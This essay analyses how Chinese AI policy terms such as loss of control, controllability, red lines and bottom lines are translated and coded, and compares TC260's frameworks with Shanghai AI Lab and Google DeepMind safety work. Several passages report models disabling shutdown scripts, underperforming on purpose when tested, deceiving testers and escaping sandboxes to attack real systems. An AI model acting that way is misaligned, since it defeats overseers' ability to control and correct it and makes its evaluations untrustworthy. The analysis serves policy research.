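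Behavioural loss of control (行为失控) is a more ordinary failure, and the agent does not need to resist anyone. The white paper that Li quotes applies the term to an agent that leaves its preset course because its objective fits the task badly, its resource management fails, or it drifts as it changes over time. The white paper also requires "unpredictable physical consequences", so a warehouse robot that drives into a shelf qualifies, but an agent that deletes a customer database may not.

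The weapons phrase, officially translated in full as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", is the most misleading for an English reader. TC260 explains that training data includes basic theory about such weapons, and that models can add to it through retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking things up in outside documents before answering. Without effective management, extremists and terrorists could use the model to learn how to design, make and use the weapons, and existing controls would fail. In this account, "loss of control" means that states lose control of the knowledge and people use it to do harm, with the model still obeying its user.

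There is good evidence that this is misuse under another name. TC260's English text of version 1.0 listed the same danger as "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" and traced it to "improper use or abuse". Sheehan and Singer also treat the weapons passage in version 2.0 as misuse and discuss loss of human control separately. In March 2026, CISS itself published a report on terrorists and criminal groups, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, with 滥用 (misuse) in the title for their use of AI. One chapter is credited to Li Qiang.

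The remedies differ too. To keep weapons knowledge from extremists, TC260 wants developers to leave sensitive material out of the training data. For an AI that escapes human control, version 2.0 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", according to Sheehan and Singer. Removing chemistry papers from the training data would do little to stop a system that resists being switched off, and shutting a system down is little help after a terrorist has read its answer.

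The last use refers to AI in general rather than a particular system. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called in September 2026 for safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He was answering questions about American warnings that AI could kill everyone, so he may have meant an AI escaping human control. But he was talking about the speed of AI development and the need for regulation, and his words would apply equally well to widespread fraud or job losses.

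### What a keyword count would find

Counting *shikong* can be a misleading way to measure how much Chinese policy focuses on autonomous AI. For example, the passages of version 2.0 that Li quotes contain the word six times, including headings. One instance is in the weapons phrase. Two are in a passage on international consensus, which first calls for controls on AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings to prevent misuse, and then for developers to test for loss of control. The other three concern keeping AI under human control and responding to incidents.

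Between three and five of the six passages concern AI systems getting out of control, depending on how the researcher codes the mixed passage. Li chose these passages for a glossary, so the proportion in the whole framework may differ. The count is too high as a measure of concern about autonomous AI, yet it misses the passage about a self-aware AI competing with humanity, which scores zero.

The same thing happens in version 3.0. From the preface to the end of the section on robots, TC260 uses *shikong* three times in the body of the text: in the heading of a principle, in a reference to agents' behaviour, and in a list of things that can go wrong in a group of robots. It does not use the word when it describes, in those same pages, models that refused to shut down, hid what they had done from testers and broke into outside systems.

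### "Uncontrolled risks" and "loss-of-control risks"

失控 is harder to translate when 风险 ("risk") follows it, because the two nouns sit side by side without a preposition and the translator has to decide how they relate. Li's English translation of version 2.0 renders 失控风险 as "uncontrolled risks" in the principle about human control and as "loss-of-control AI risks" in the passage on international consensus.

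An uncontrolled risk is any risk that nobody is managing, such as a leak of customer data that a company has made no plans for, whereas a loss-of-control risk is the possibility that people will lose control of something. A coder who reads "uncontrolled risks" could reasonably file the sentence under general risk management, and a search for "loss of control" would not find it.

The context makes "risks of losing control" a better translation here than "uncontrolled risks". The Chinese sentence is about *shikong* risks that threaten human survival and development, and its next clause is about keeping AI under human control at all times.

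State media added another translation, "runaway risks." *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, uses it in reporting an explanation by Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, that the new principle guards against such risks to human survival. The article uses "loss of control" for the principle itself and in a passage about terrorists learning about weapons, so a search for that phrase would miss Hong's sentence about human survival.

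### *Kekong* and *zizhu kekong*

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is in form the opposite of *shikong*, and it appears in many official promises about AI. Guo, for example, said that China wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". In its 2024 report on managing AI risks, *人工智能风险治理报告*, CAICT traces the idea to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which Xi Jinping called for continually improving the *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI.

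The word doesn't specify who should control what. TC260 applies it to quite different things:

- In version 1.0, developers should use alignment methods, which shape a model's behaviour to human values, to keep "value and ethical risks" controllable.
- In version 2.0, guardrails that filter a model's inputs and outputs should make the generated content controllable.
- In version 3.0, controllability is something that a model may undermine by refusing to shut down.
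- Version 3.0 also calls for a "controllable" regulatory sandbox, a setting in which companies can try out new products under supervision.

Only the third of these has much to do with an AI escaping human control. A company that promises "controllable AI" may mean that its model can be stopped, that its output follows content rules, or that its risks are low enough to manage. Coding the promise as being about loss of control would credit the company with a commitment it may never have considered.

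*Zizhu kekong* (自主可控), by contrast, usually means that China, or a Chinese organization, owns and controls a technology without depending on foreign suppliers. English translations include "independent and controllable" and "self-reliant and controllable". The term reflects a fear of foreign export restrictions, which TC260 lists among supply-chain risks in versions 1.0 and 3.0. The remedy is to produce the technology domestically rather than to add an off switch.

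The phrase *zizhu kekong* is about who owns the technology, but its first half can cause a bad mistranslation. *Zizhu* means "on one's own", and in other passages TC260 uses it for AI systems that act autonomously, as when a model acquires outside resources by itself. The literal translation of 自主可控的人工智能 is "autonomous and controllable AI", which looks like a promise to keep autonomous systems under control. A model with Chinese chips, Chinese software and a Chinese developer could be fully *zizhu kekong* and still resist being shut down.

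Sheehan finds a national-security sense in the party's "reliable and controllable" slogan, so plain *kekong* can carry some of the meaning of *zizhu kekong*. It more likely refers to self-reliance in a strategy document about chips or supply chains, and to control over a model's behaviour in instructions for testing the model.

### From a future danger to reported incidents

Version 1.0 already included the escape scenario, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". TC260 listed it last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. The official English translation describes "a risk" that AI will acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control. In Outlook India's account, which comes from Reuters, TC260 said more cautiously that this "could not be ruled out".

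A table at the end of version 1.0, from 2024, matches each risk with countermeasures. For an uncontrollable AI, it cites only one line, on emergency controls for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety. TC260 also asked users in those sectors to keep AI under human authorization and control. The English version uses the phrase "loss of control" elsewhere, in a passage about ordinary systems in finance, energy, self-driving and medical diagnosis that fail because of improper use or an outside attack.

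In September 2025 TC260 added a sudden leap in intelligence to the loss-of-control scenario. It also added the principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) and an appendix that calls for human control at critical stages, with people keeping the final decision. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, said on the regulator's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

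These additions are evidence of growing concern about AI escaping human control, but the new name for the weapons risk is not. TC260 called this risk misuse in version 1.0 and *shikong* in version 2.0. Version 1.0 mentions non-experts and version 2.0 mentions extremists and terrorists, but in both the harm comes from people who use the AI. A researcher who counted *shikong* in both versions would record part of this relabeling as rising concern about autonomous AI.

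In version 3.0, TC260 kept the principle's heading but rewrote the text below it. The 2025 text warned of *shikong* risks that threaten human survival and development. The 2026 text starts with agents' behavioural loss of control (智能体行为失控), which it describes as a prominent risk, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Although the principle is about loss of control, it also mentions preventing misuse. TC260 still mentions threats to human survival, but under the principle about ensuring safety, and it now calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks.

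The most important change is in the list of technical risks. Under "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期), TC260 warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and resources without authorization, deceive its testers or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside this entry cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script and kept working, performed worse on purpose because they noticed they were being tested, or escaped isolation and broke into real systems to improve their scores.

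The 2024 document discussed uncontrollable AI as a future ethical problem. TC260's 2026 document describes reported incidents and lists them among the model's own technical flaws, but still places the larger possibility of AI breaking away from human control under wider effects on society. The preface also raises the concern that, with AI that improves itself, the speed and direction of the technology could go beyond what people can foresee and control. Anyone tracing how Chinese thinking on loss of control has developed needs to read all three parts, and would miss much of it by searching for *shikong*.

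### The agent policy of May 2026

Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, China's cyberspace regulator, economic planner and industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. Reuters reported that it names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Reuters' summary in The Standard, developers must get better at discovering improper behaviour by an agent, intervening in it, blocking it and recovering from it. They must also guard against manipulated algorithms, software flaws and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system relies on. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

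These measures suggest that the policy is mainly about agents that depart from their set behaviour while in use, whether because of hostile outsiders or faults. A developer could meet every requirement without testing whether its model would copy itself or resist shutdown. But the policy has some bearing on escape, because the ability to intervene in an agent and block it would be useful against a model that did either.

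"Operational loss of control" is Reuters' English and should not go into a dataset as the policy's own wording. "Operational" might describe a system while it is running or the way a person operates it. Reuters also calls the document both a "policy" and "rules", which leaves its legal force unclear. Outlook India repeats the phrase, but it relies on the same Reuters report, so it is not separate confirmation.

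On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, described the more serious danger in concrete terms. She called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (here, closed testing environments), get around safety limits and attack real production systems. This is much closer to what English writers mean by "loss of control", although Reuters' summary of her remarks doesn't use the term.

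### Google DeepMind's narrower category

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of the safety framework of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of the US company Alphabet. One addition covers scenarios in which "models may resist human shutdown or control" (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework*, 2025).

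That description is much narrower than Li's definition. The chatbot that invented a court case and the trading program that is too fast to stop would both count under Li's definition, but they fall outside Google's scenarios because neither resists anyone. The terrorist helped by a chatbot also falls outside them, although TC260 uses *shikong* for that case. The models in TC260's box that disabled their shutdown scripts would fit Google's description well.

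The English term also creates a search problem, because Google covers this subject under "misalignment", a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, the company merged that area with the risks from AI that does machine-learning research, and added a glossary, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. TC260's preface similarly connects self-improving AI with human control. Searching the Google document only for "loss of control" and the Chinese one only for *shikong* could miss the passages where the two documents are most alike.

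### A coding test

A researcher can avoid most of these errors by ignoring the keyword at first and looking at what happens in the passage. If a person uses an AI system to do harm they intended, the code is misuse. If the system goes wrong by itself and also evades or resists correction, the code is loss of control in the sense of a frontier safety framework. If it goes wrong by itself but does not evade or resist correction, the code is malfunction. A passage too vague to classify, such as a bare promise of *kekong* AI, stays unspecified. The same test applies to a company's own heading, including the loss-of-control category in DeepSeek's policy.

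The test gives the following results for three short passages from TC260's framework:

| Passage | Meaning in context | Contains *shikong*? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 (version 2.0) | Extremists use a model to learn about weapons | Yes | Misuse |
| 单体失控 (version 3.0) | One robot in a group goes out of control and may disrupt the others | Yes | Malfunction |
| 自行修改或禁用关闭脚本 (version 3.0) | A model rewrites or disables the script meant to shut it down | No | Loss of control |

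The robot passage has to be interpreted, because TC260 does not explain why the robot goes out of control. TC260 lists infiltration by attackers as a separate cause, so a fault is the more likely explanation, and nothing suggests that the robot resists correction. A keyword search would find the weapons and robot passages but miss the only one of the three in which a model resists human control.

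## Red lines and bottom lines

Chinese texts on AI policy often express a limit as a red line (*hongxian*, 红线), which nobody may cross, or as a bottom line (*dixian*, 底线), a minimum that somebody must preserve. Most Chinese texts do not use "red line" simply to mean a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company promises to act. Readers who know the US frameworks may misread the term this way.

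### A ceiling and a floor

In town planning, a red line on a plan marks the boundary that a building may not cross, and Chinese officials also use the term for other strict limits. *Dixian* ("bottom line") can mean the end line of a basketball court or, figuratively, the least that someone will accept.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let $h$ measure a hazard, such as how much a model helps someone who is trying to make a nerve agent, and let $s$ measure something worth protecting, such as the share of a power grid that human operators can still control. A red line caps the hazard, and a bottom line puts a floor under the thing protected:

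$$h < h^{*} \qquad\qquad s > s^{*}$$

The starred values are the limits. Writers can use either term without giving a value, and they often do.

"Red line" translates well, since English-speaking diplomats use it in much the same way, but "bottom line" does not. The English phrase comes from accounting, where the last line shows the profit or loss, and it usually means the main point or the final result. An English reader would take "safety is the bottom line" to mean that safety matters most. The Chinese 安全是底线 means that safety must not fall below some minimum, whatever else a company is pursuing, so a developer could honour it while putting most of its effort into speed.

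China Policy's *baseline thinking* uses "baseline" instead and explains it as the absolute limit of some value. This avoids the accounting sense of "bottom line", but engineers use "baseline" for the starting point from which they measure change. Chinese has a separate word for that starting point, *jixian* (基线), which is also translated as "baseline". In the English text of their joint commitments on the Chinese security news site Secrss, the companies promise to define "realistic security and safety risk baselines". Anyone coding that promise should check the Chinese word before treating it as a minimum.

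### Preparing for the worst

Since becoming party leader in November 2012, Xi Jinping has repeatedly urged officials to practise *dixian siwei* (底线思维), literally "bottom-line thinking". Xi'an International Studies University's bilingual glossary entry, *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), translates it as "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios". This is much closer to the Chinese meaning than the literal translation, which an English speaker might take as advice to watch profits. According to the entry's Chinese explanation, someone who thinks this way calculates risks carefully, estimates the worst that could happen and accepts it. Officials should face problems openly and prepare for the bad outcome while working for the best one.

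The English version leaves out accepting the worst case. The Chinese ends with controlling risks and "holding the bottom line" (守住底线), but the English has only "risk management and contingency planning", so English readers don't learn that there is a minimum officials must hold.

In January 2019 Xi opened a seminar on bottom-line thinking for provincial and ministerial leaders. *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the official summary of his speech in Chinese and English. Local officials put bottom-line thinking into practice by drawing up plans against "major risks". CSIS's *How the CCP Governs* includes one that the party committee of Niangziguan, a town in Shanxi province, issued that May to carry out the spirit of the speech, following a similar plan from the county.

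A second phrase now often accompanies it. In 2023 Xi told his national security team to "adhere to bottom-line thinking and worst-case scenario thinking", as The Week's *Xi Jinping tells national security team to prepare for 'worst-case scenario'* reported. The Chinese for the second is *jixian siwei* (极限思维), literally "limit thinking", which Meng, in *The Value and Significance of Bottom-Line Thinking*, describes as following a major issue through to its most extreme circumstances. So "worst-case" in an English text may translate either phrase, depending on whether the translator worked like the university or like the state news agency. (This *jixian* also sounds like the word for "baseline", but the characters differ.)

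Party scholars have also applied the idea to AI. Weng, of the Central Party School, uses "Chernobyl disasters" as a metaphor for extreme AI risks in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*. Weng complains that existing research looks only at the process and outcome of a risk and pays too little attention to the agents behind it. A text in this tradition can treat catastrophe as a serious risk without setting any limit, because it is about how to prepare.

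### Limits with and without a number

China's best-known red line is the government's target of keeping at least 1.8 billion *mu* (about 120 million hectares) of arable land. A land survey can show whether the government has met it. The ecological protection red line (生态保护红线) is a set of boundaries that officials draw on a map around areas such as wetlands and water sources. The map shows whether a proposed factory would fall inside them.

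The farmland example also shows that a red line can set a minimum. Whether a limit looks like a floor or a ceiling can depend on which quantity the writer measures. If China had 1.9 billion *mu* of farmland, "keep at least 1.8 billion" and "lose no more than 0.1 billion" would be the same rule. A coder should record the quantity and the direction of the limit rather than infer either from the term used.

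Political lines are usually much looser. In 2013 officials put forward seven *dixian* for the internet, including the socialist system, the national interest and morality. Nobody can measure how close a website is to crossing any of these. The party theorist Xin Ming gave a similar list in the Central Party School's *Study Times*, according to CCAS, an Indian research centre. His bottom lines include no challenge to party rule, no systemic financial risk and no breach of environmental red lines. Since his list of bottom lines mentions red lines, it is a further reason not to rely on the label.

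In November 2024 Xi gave Washington "four red lines", on Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and China's right to development. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that these look vague at first but have a clear meaning. They may be clear as priorities, but they don't specify how large an arms sale to Taiwan would cross the line, and Beijing can decide that afterwards. CFR also thinks that China probably expects the United States to ignore the lines, and that China benefits from being able to say it gave a warning.

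A limit is checkable only if it has a measurable trigger, an action that follows, and a person or body that decides. The farmland rule comes close to having all three, and the AI texts vary in how close they come.

### Shanghai's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Lab has done the most to make red lines testable. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* traces this approach to the July 2024 World AI Conference, where the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a "45-degree law" under which safety should improve in proportion to capability. A year later, an official from the state planning agency praised the law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

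*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) plots the idea on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Capability and safety advance together along the diagonal. The red lines are in the lower right, where a system is highly capable and its safety lags far behind. This region represents irreversible and catastrophic outcomes. The yellow line is an early warning that a system is approaching this region. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter safeguards.

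On this graph, whether a model falls in the red region depends on its safeguards as well as its capability, so two equally capable models could fall on different sides of the boundary if one had much better safeguards. The graph is only an illustration, and Yang and colleagues attach no numbers to either line.

The framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025 defines the lines in more detail. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. Shanghai AI Lab applied both in an accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). To find the threat scenarios, the evaluators consider the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model's knowledge of virology is more dangerous if a hostile person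 with a laboratory can use the model without filters.

The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model as normal and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model requires stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red-zone model, the report calls for suspending development, deployment or both until the risks are adequately mitigated.

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. None of the 18 crossed a red line.

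| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model over the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model over the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
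| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

The last two rows show the method's limits. For biological and chemical risks, the evaluators wanted more detailed threat modelling before making a firmer claim, so the result is not a pass. They assigned no zone for collusion because it depends on more than a single model's capability. Red lines are also difficult to test directly when they are outcomes, such as an epidemic, because the harm would have to happen first. The tests instead measure abilities and tendencies that might lead to those outcomes, and the evaluators have to judge how close a model is to the red line.

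The zero is best cited with its date, because Concordia AI reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on its separate risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold".

The lines are also less prominent in the laboratory's newer work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the risk analysis in February 2026 with 13 newer models. Its abstract and introduction mention neither red nor yellow lines, and the summary table no longer has a column for zones. It reports that one training method reduced the shift in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36%, but without a line for comparison, a reader can't tell whether that improvement would move a model from yellow to green. The project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists this update as the current version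 and describes scales of severity and likelihood without mentioning the lines.

### The Beijing dialogue's five red lines

Yang and colleagues took the content of their red lines from a meeting of scientists held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories to the resulting statement, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The English version is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chinese media have circulated it as 北京AI安全国际共识, "Beijing International Consensus on AI Safety". That title includes *anquan* but not 红线 ("red lines"), so a search of Chinese titles for 红线 would miss it.

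The signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless people have expressly agreed to this and helped;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
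- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Three of the five red lines limit what a system is *able* to do. The line on power-seeking concerns what the system does, and the one on weapons concerns its effect on other people. A system that could copy itself would cross the line on copying even if it had never done so, but one that could seize power would not cross the line on power-seeking if it never tried. Chinese can make this distinction with 能够 ("be able to"). 不应能够复制 means "should not be able to copy", while 不应复制 means only "should not copy". A translator who drops 能够 changes a limit on capability into a limit on conduct, so a coder comparing the two languages should check each line for it.

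None of the five red lines sets a numerical threshold. "Unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are open to interpretation, and the signatories acknowledged this by calling for methods to put the lines into practice before systems came close to crossing them. They were more specific about enforcement. They said governments should register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and countries should gain access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their rules meet a common standard. They also said developers should have to prove that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specified that developers should demonstrate this to their domestic authorities.

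All of this is a proposal from scientists and policy experts, who have no power to impose it. At the AI summit in Seoul, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, described red lines as risks that may be "intolerable to the international community". That description leaves open who would speak for the community. At the July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, the signatories asked for "verifiable behavioral red lines". "Verifiable" addresses the missing measurements, and "behavioral" suggests more emphasis on what systems do than on what they could do.

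### Bottom lines in AI policy

Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab has used both vocabularies. He co-wrote the 45-degree paper, which uses red and yellow lines. In his commentary on the regulator's website about version 2.0 of TC260's framework, he referred instead to guarding the "bottom line" of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to Jiang. In the earlier notation, that phrase gives three different kinds of $s$ and no $s^{*}$. It also groups human extinction with social stability, which Chinese officials may invoke over a protest or an online rumour. A coder should not treat the phrase as a threshold for catastrophic risk, even though it covers such risk.

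According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, Zhuang Rongwen, then head of the Cyberspace Administration, said in August 2024 that China would maintain "safety/security bottom lines" by developing standards for safety testing and emergency response. He also said it would prevent misuse such as leaks of personal information and fake content. He did not specify a minimum level of safety, which the standards would have to set.

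| Text | Measurable trigger | Action | Decision-maker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai red lines | In part, through tests of related capabilities | Suspend development, deployment or both | The developer, by implication | *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* |
| Beijing red lines | None yet | Registration, audits, limits on market access | National regulators and international auditors, if governments agree | IDAIS |
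| Wang's bottom line | None | None | None | Jiang |
| Zhuang's bottom lines | Left to future standards | Testing and emergency response | Not stated | Concordia AI |

The first row includes the words "by implication" because the framework is a guideline for developers. Shanghai AI Lab can't suspend a model that belongs to OpenAI or Alibaba, so a red-zone result for another company's model would be a published opinion.

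Chinese officials have also called for firmer legal limits on AI, with precise "red lines and high lines" (Jiang 2025, *Officials call for legal 'red lines' to guide AI growth*). "High lines" could be a literal translation of 高线, a party term for a high standard to aim at, or short for 高压线 ("high-voltage lines"), meaning prohibitions that carry punishment. Because these meanings differ, the English phrase shouldn't go into a dataset until somebody has found the original Chinese.

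### Is a red line a capability threshold?

METR (2025), a US group that evaluates AI systems, compared the published frontier safety frameworks. It defines capability thresholds as points at which specific capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". It separately lists conditions for halting deployment, which are commitments to stop deploying a model if a dangerous capability appears before suitable safeguards are in place.

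There is a good case for treating Shanghai's red lines as equivalent to these thresholds. The laboratory describes red lines as "intolerable thresholds". It studies many of the same dangers as US developers and ran some of its tests with Inspect, the British AI institute's evaluation software. AI Frontiers cites Jack Clark of Anthropic on this convergence in risks and methods. The Chinese lines are imprecise, but that alone is not a reason to reject the comparison, since some American thresholds are vague too. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison of frontier safety frameworks with international risk standards, finds that the frameworks often don't explicitly state why a threshold was chosen. METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

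The case against rests on what happens after a model reaches the limit. Let $c$ be a model's capability and $m$ the strength of its safeguards:

| Limit | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US capability threshold | $c \geq c^{*}$ | Raise safeguards to at least $m^{*}$ |
| US halting condition | $c \geq c^{*}$ and $m < m^{*}$ | Stop deployment |
| Shanghai yellow line | Early-warning scenario reached | Strengthen safeguards, control release |
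| Shanghai red line | $h \geq h^{*}$ | Suspend until the risk is adequately mitigated |

A company expects its models to cross capability thresholds as they improve. Suppose its threshold for biological risk is 60 points on some test and a new model scores 70. Following its framework, the company screens requests, secures the model's weights and releases the model. A researcher who translated "capability threshold" as 红线 ("red line") would record that the company crossed a red line and released the model anyway, which a Chinese reader would consider a serious breach.

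The opposite mistake is less dramatic but probably more common. If a Chinese policy contained only a commitment never to release a model over a red line, a coder who equated red lines with thresholds might wrongly conclude that it also included a plan for strengthening safeguards at that point.

The two kinds of limit also measure different things. Suppose the company in the example released the 70-point model as open weights instead. Its capability would be the same, but the hazard would be greater because anyone could download it and remove the filters. Shanghai's method accounts for this by considering the deployment environment and the source of the threat. A capability threshold does not reflect the difference, although a US framework may address it in its rules on safeguards.

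The case against is stronger, and the Shanghai researchers' own words support it. Yang and colleagues say that the *yellow* line should "complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Like a capability threshold, the yellow line marks the point at which a developer should take more care, before the worst outcome is close. The founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association similarly calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks.

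A comparison should therefore group Shanghai's yellow lines with US capability thresholds, and its red lines with the conditions for halting deployment. The second match is looser because Shanghai's red zone can also stop development, while METR's category covers only deployment. The Beijing lines need to be sorted individually, since the one on self-copying limits a capability and the one on power-seeking limits behaviour. For a company's own text, such as DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, the coder should first look for the promised action, and should not record a threshold just because the text says "red line".

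## Official, independent and machine translations compared

How firmly a company commits to testing its models often depends on a single word, such as "will", "should" or "may". Chinese writers frequently leave such words out, and translators add them because the English would otherwise sound incomplete. Anyone who codes the English text may therefore be coding the translator's choice. This can happen in official, independent and machine translations, though the typical mistakes differ.

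### What each translation is good for

An official translation is the best guide to how an issuer wants foreigners to read a document, but it is weaker evidence of what the issuer told Chinese developers, who read the Chinese. Sheehan and Singer see the official English of TC260's first two frameworks as one sign that the committee had foreign readers in mind, but they conclude that version 2.0 is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity week, and China took a different AI initiative to the United Nations the week after. The English may have had less careful editing as a result, and TC260 misspells "management" in the contents list of version 3.0.

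Some bilingual documents, including many contracts and terms of service, specify which language prevails if the texts differ. Such a clause can favour either language, so a researcher should copy it into the notes rather than assume that the Chinese prevails. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, treaty texts that the parties have authenticated in several languages are equally authoritative unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. The English version of a policy paper doesn't get equal authority just because the issuer attached it. SESEC describes the English of version 2.0 as a translation at the back of the Chinese text. If a document has no prevailing-language clause, the Chinese is the safer authority because the drafters worked in Chinese.

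Readers can mistake a disclaimer for a prevailing-language clause. SESEC's reprint of TC260's version 1.0 disclaims liability for any inaccuracy in the English. This protects SESEC, which did not write the translation, but does not determine which language prevails.

A good independent translation lets readers check it. For the generative AI standard, CSET provides the Chinese title, the two agencies that issued it, the dates it was issued and took effect, a link to the Chinese text and an archived copy. The drawbacks are that independent translations can appear late and depend on the translator's interpretation. The standard took effect in November 2025, and CSET's translation appeared in May 2026. CSET used "safety" in the title, where the drafters' own English version used "security".

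Newsletters are quicker but less careful with names and categories. Geopolitechs translated the regulator's notice about version 2.0 and gave TC260's name as the "National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee". TC260's own covers use "National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity", so a reader could think these are two different committees. The same article says version 1.0 had three types of risk, including derivative ones. TC260's text of version 1.0 has only two, and the addition of the derivative category was one of the main changes in version 2.0.

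Machine translation is most useful for deciding which documents to read closely. A researcher can run fifty policies through software in an afternoon and pick out the ones with a passage on biological weapons. But the output usually reads well even when it is wrong, so mistakes are hard to notice. The CADE page with the stray "ChatGPT said:" calls the second framework an "updated set of rules", which makes non-binding guidance sound compulsory. The page is a summary, and an editor may have chosen those words, so it doesn't prove that ChatGPT mistranslated anything. The stray text does show that an institution can publish chatbot output without proofreading it carefully.

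### Two names for CnAISDA

The coalition behind the 2025 industry commitments is called 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 in Chinese, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, puts "safety" before "development", omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

The new order is probably meant for a foreign audience. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) find that the coalition's main function is to represent China in international discussions, including those with other countries' AI safety institutes. It presents itself as their counterpart, and a name that begins with "AI Safety" makes that comparison easier for foreigners.

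"Development and security" is a stock phrase in Chinese policy, normally written in that order. TC260's frameworks, for example, call for 发展和安全并重, which the English text of version 1.0 translates as "equal emphasis on development and security". Development comes first in both languages, even though the phrase expressly gives the two equal weight. The coalition's names are therefore not enough to conclude that the Chinese one reveals its real priorities and the English one hides them.

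The coalition's actions are better evidence of its priorities than either of its names. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models or do other safety work inside China, although several of its members already ran their own tests. They thought the government backed it largely to gain a place in global discussions, while the experts involved appeared truly worried about catastrophic risks.

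The change of noun matters more in practice, because "association" suggests a single organization with members and officers, whereas "research network" fits the structure Singer and colleagues describe, in which universities, laboratories and research bodies keep their separate identities. Neither noun shows how close the coalition is to the state. According to Singer and colleagues, its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear.

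The names also complicate searches. Geopolitechs uses the word order of the English name but the noun from the Chinese one, writing "China AI Safety and Development Network", while IT之家 shortens the Chinese name to 研究网络 ("research network"). A researcher who translated "Association" back into Chinese would search for 协会, which isn't in the coalition's Chinese name.

### One glossary entry in two languages

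Li Qiang's entry on *shikong* is easy to compare across languages because Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) prints the Chinese and the English one after the other. In three of the passages Li quotes from version 2.0, the English differs from the Chinese in ways that could affect a comparison.

| Chinese | Close translation | English in the glossary | Effect |
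|---|---|---|---|
| 如不能有效管控 | If this cannot be effectively controlled | "Without insufficient management" | Reverses the condition |
| 开发者定期进行测试 | Developers regularly carry out tests | "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing" | Adds an obligation |
| 不排除 | It cannot be ruled out that | "may" | Removes some of the caution |

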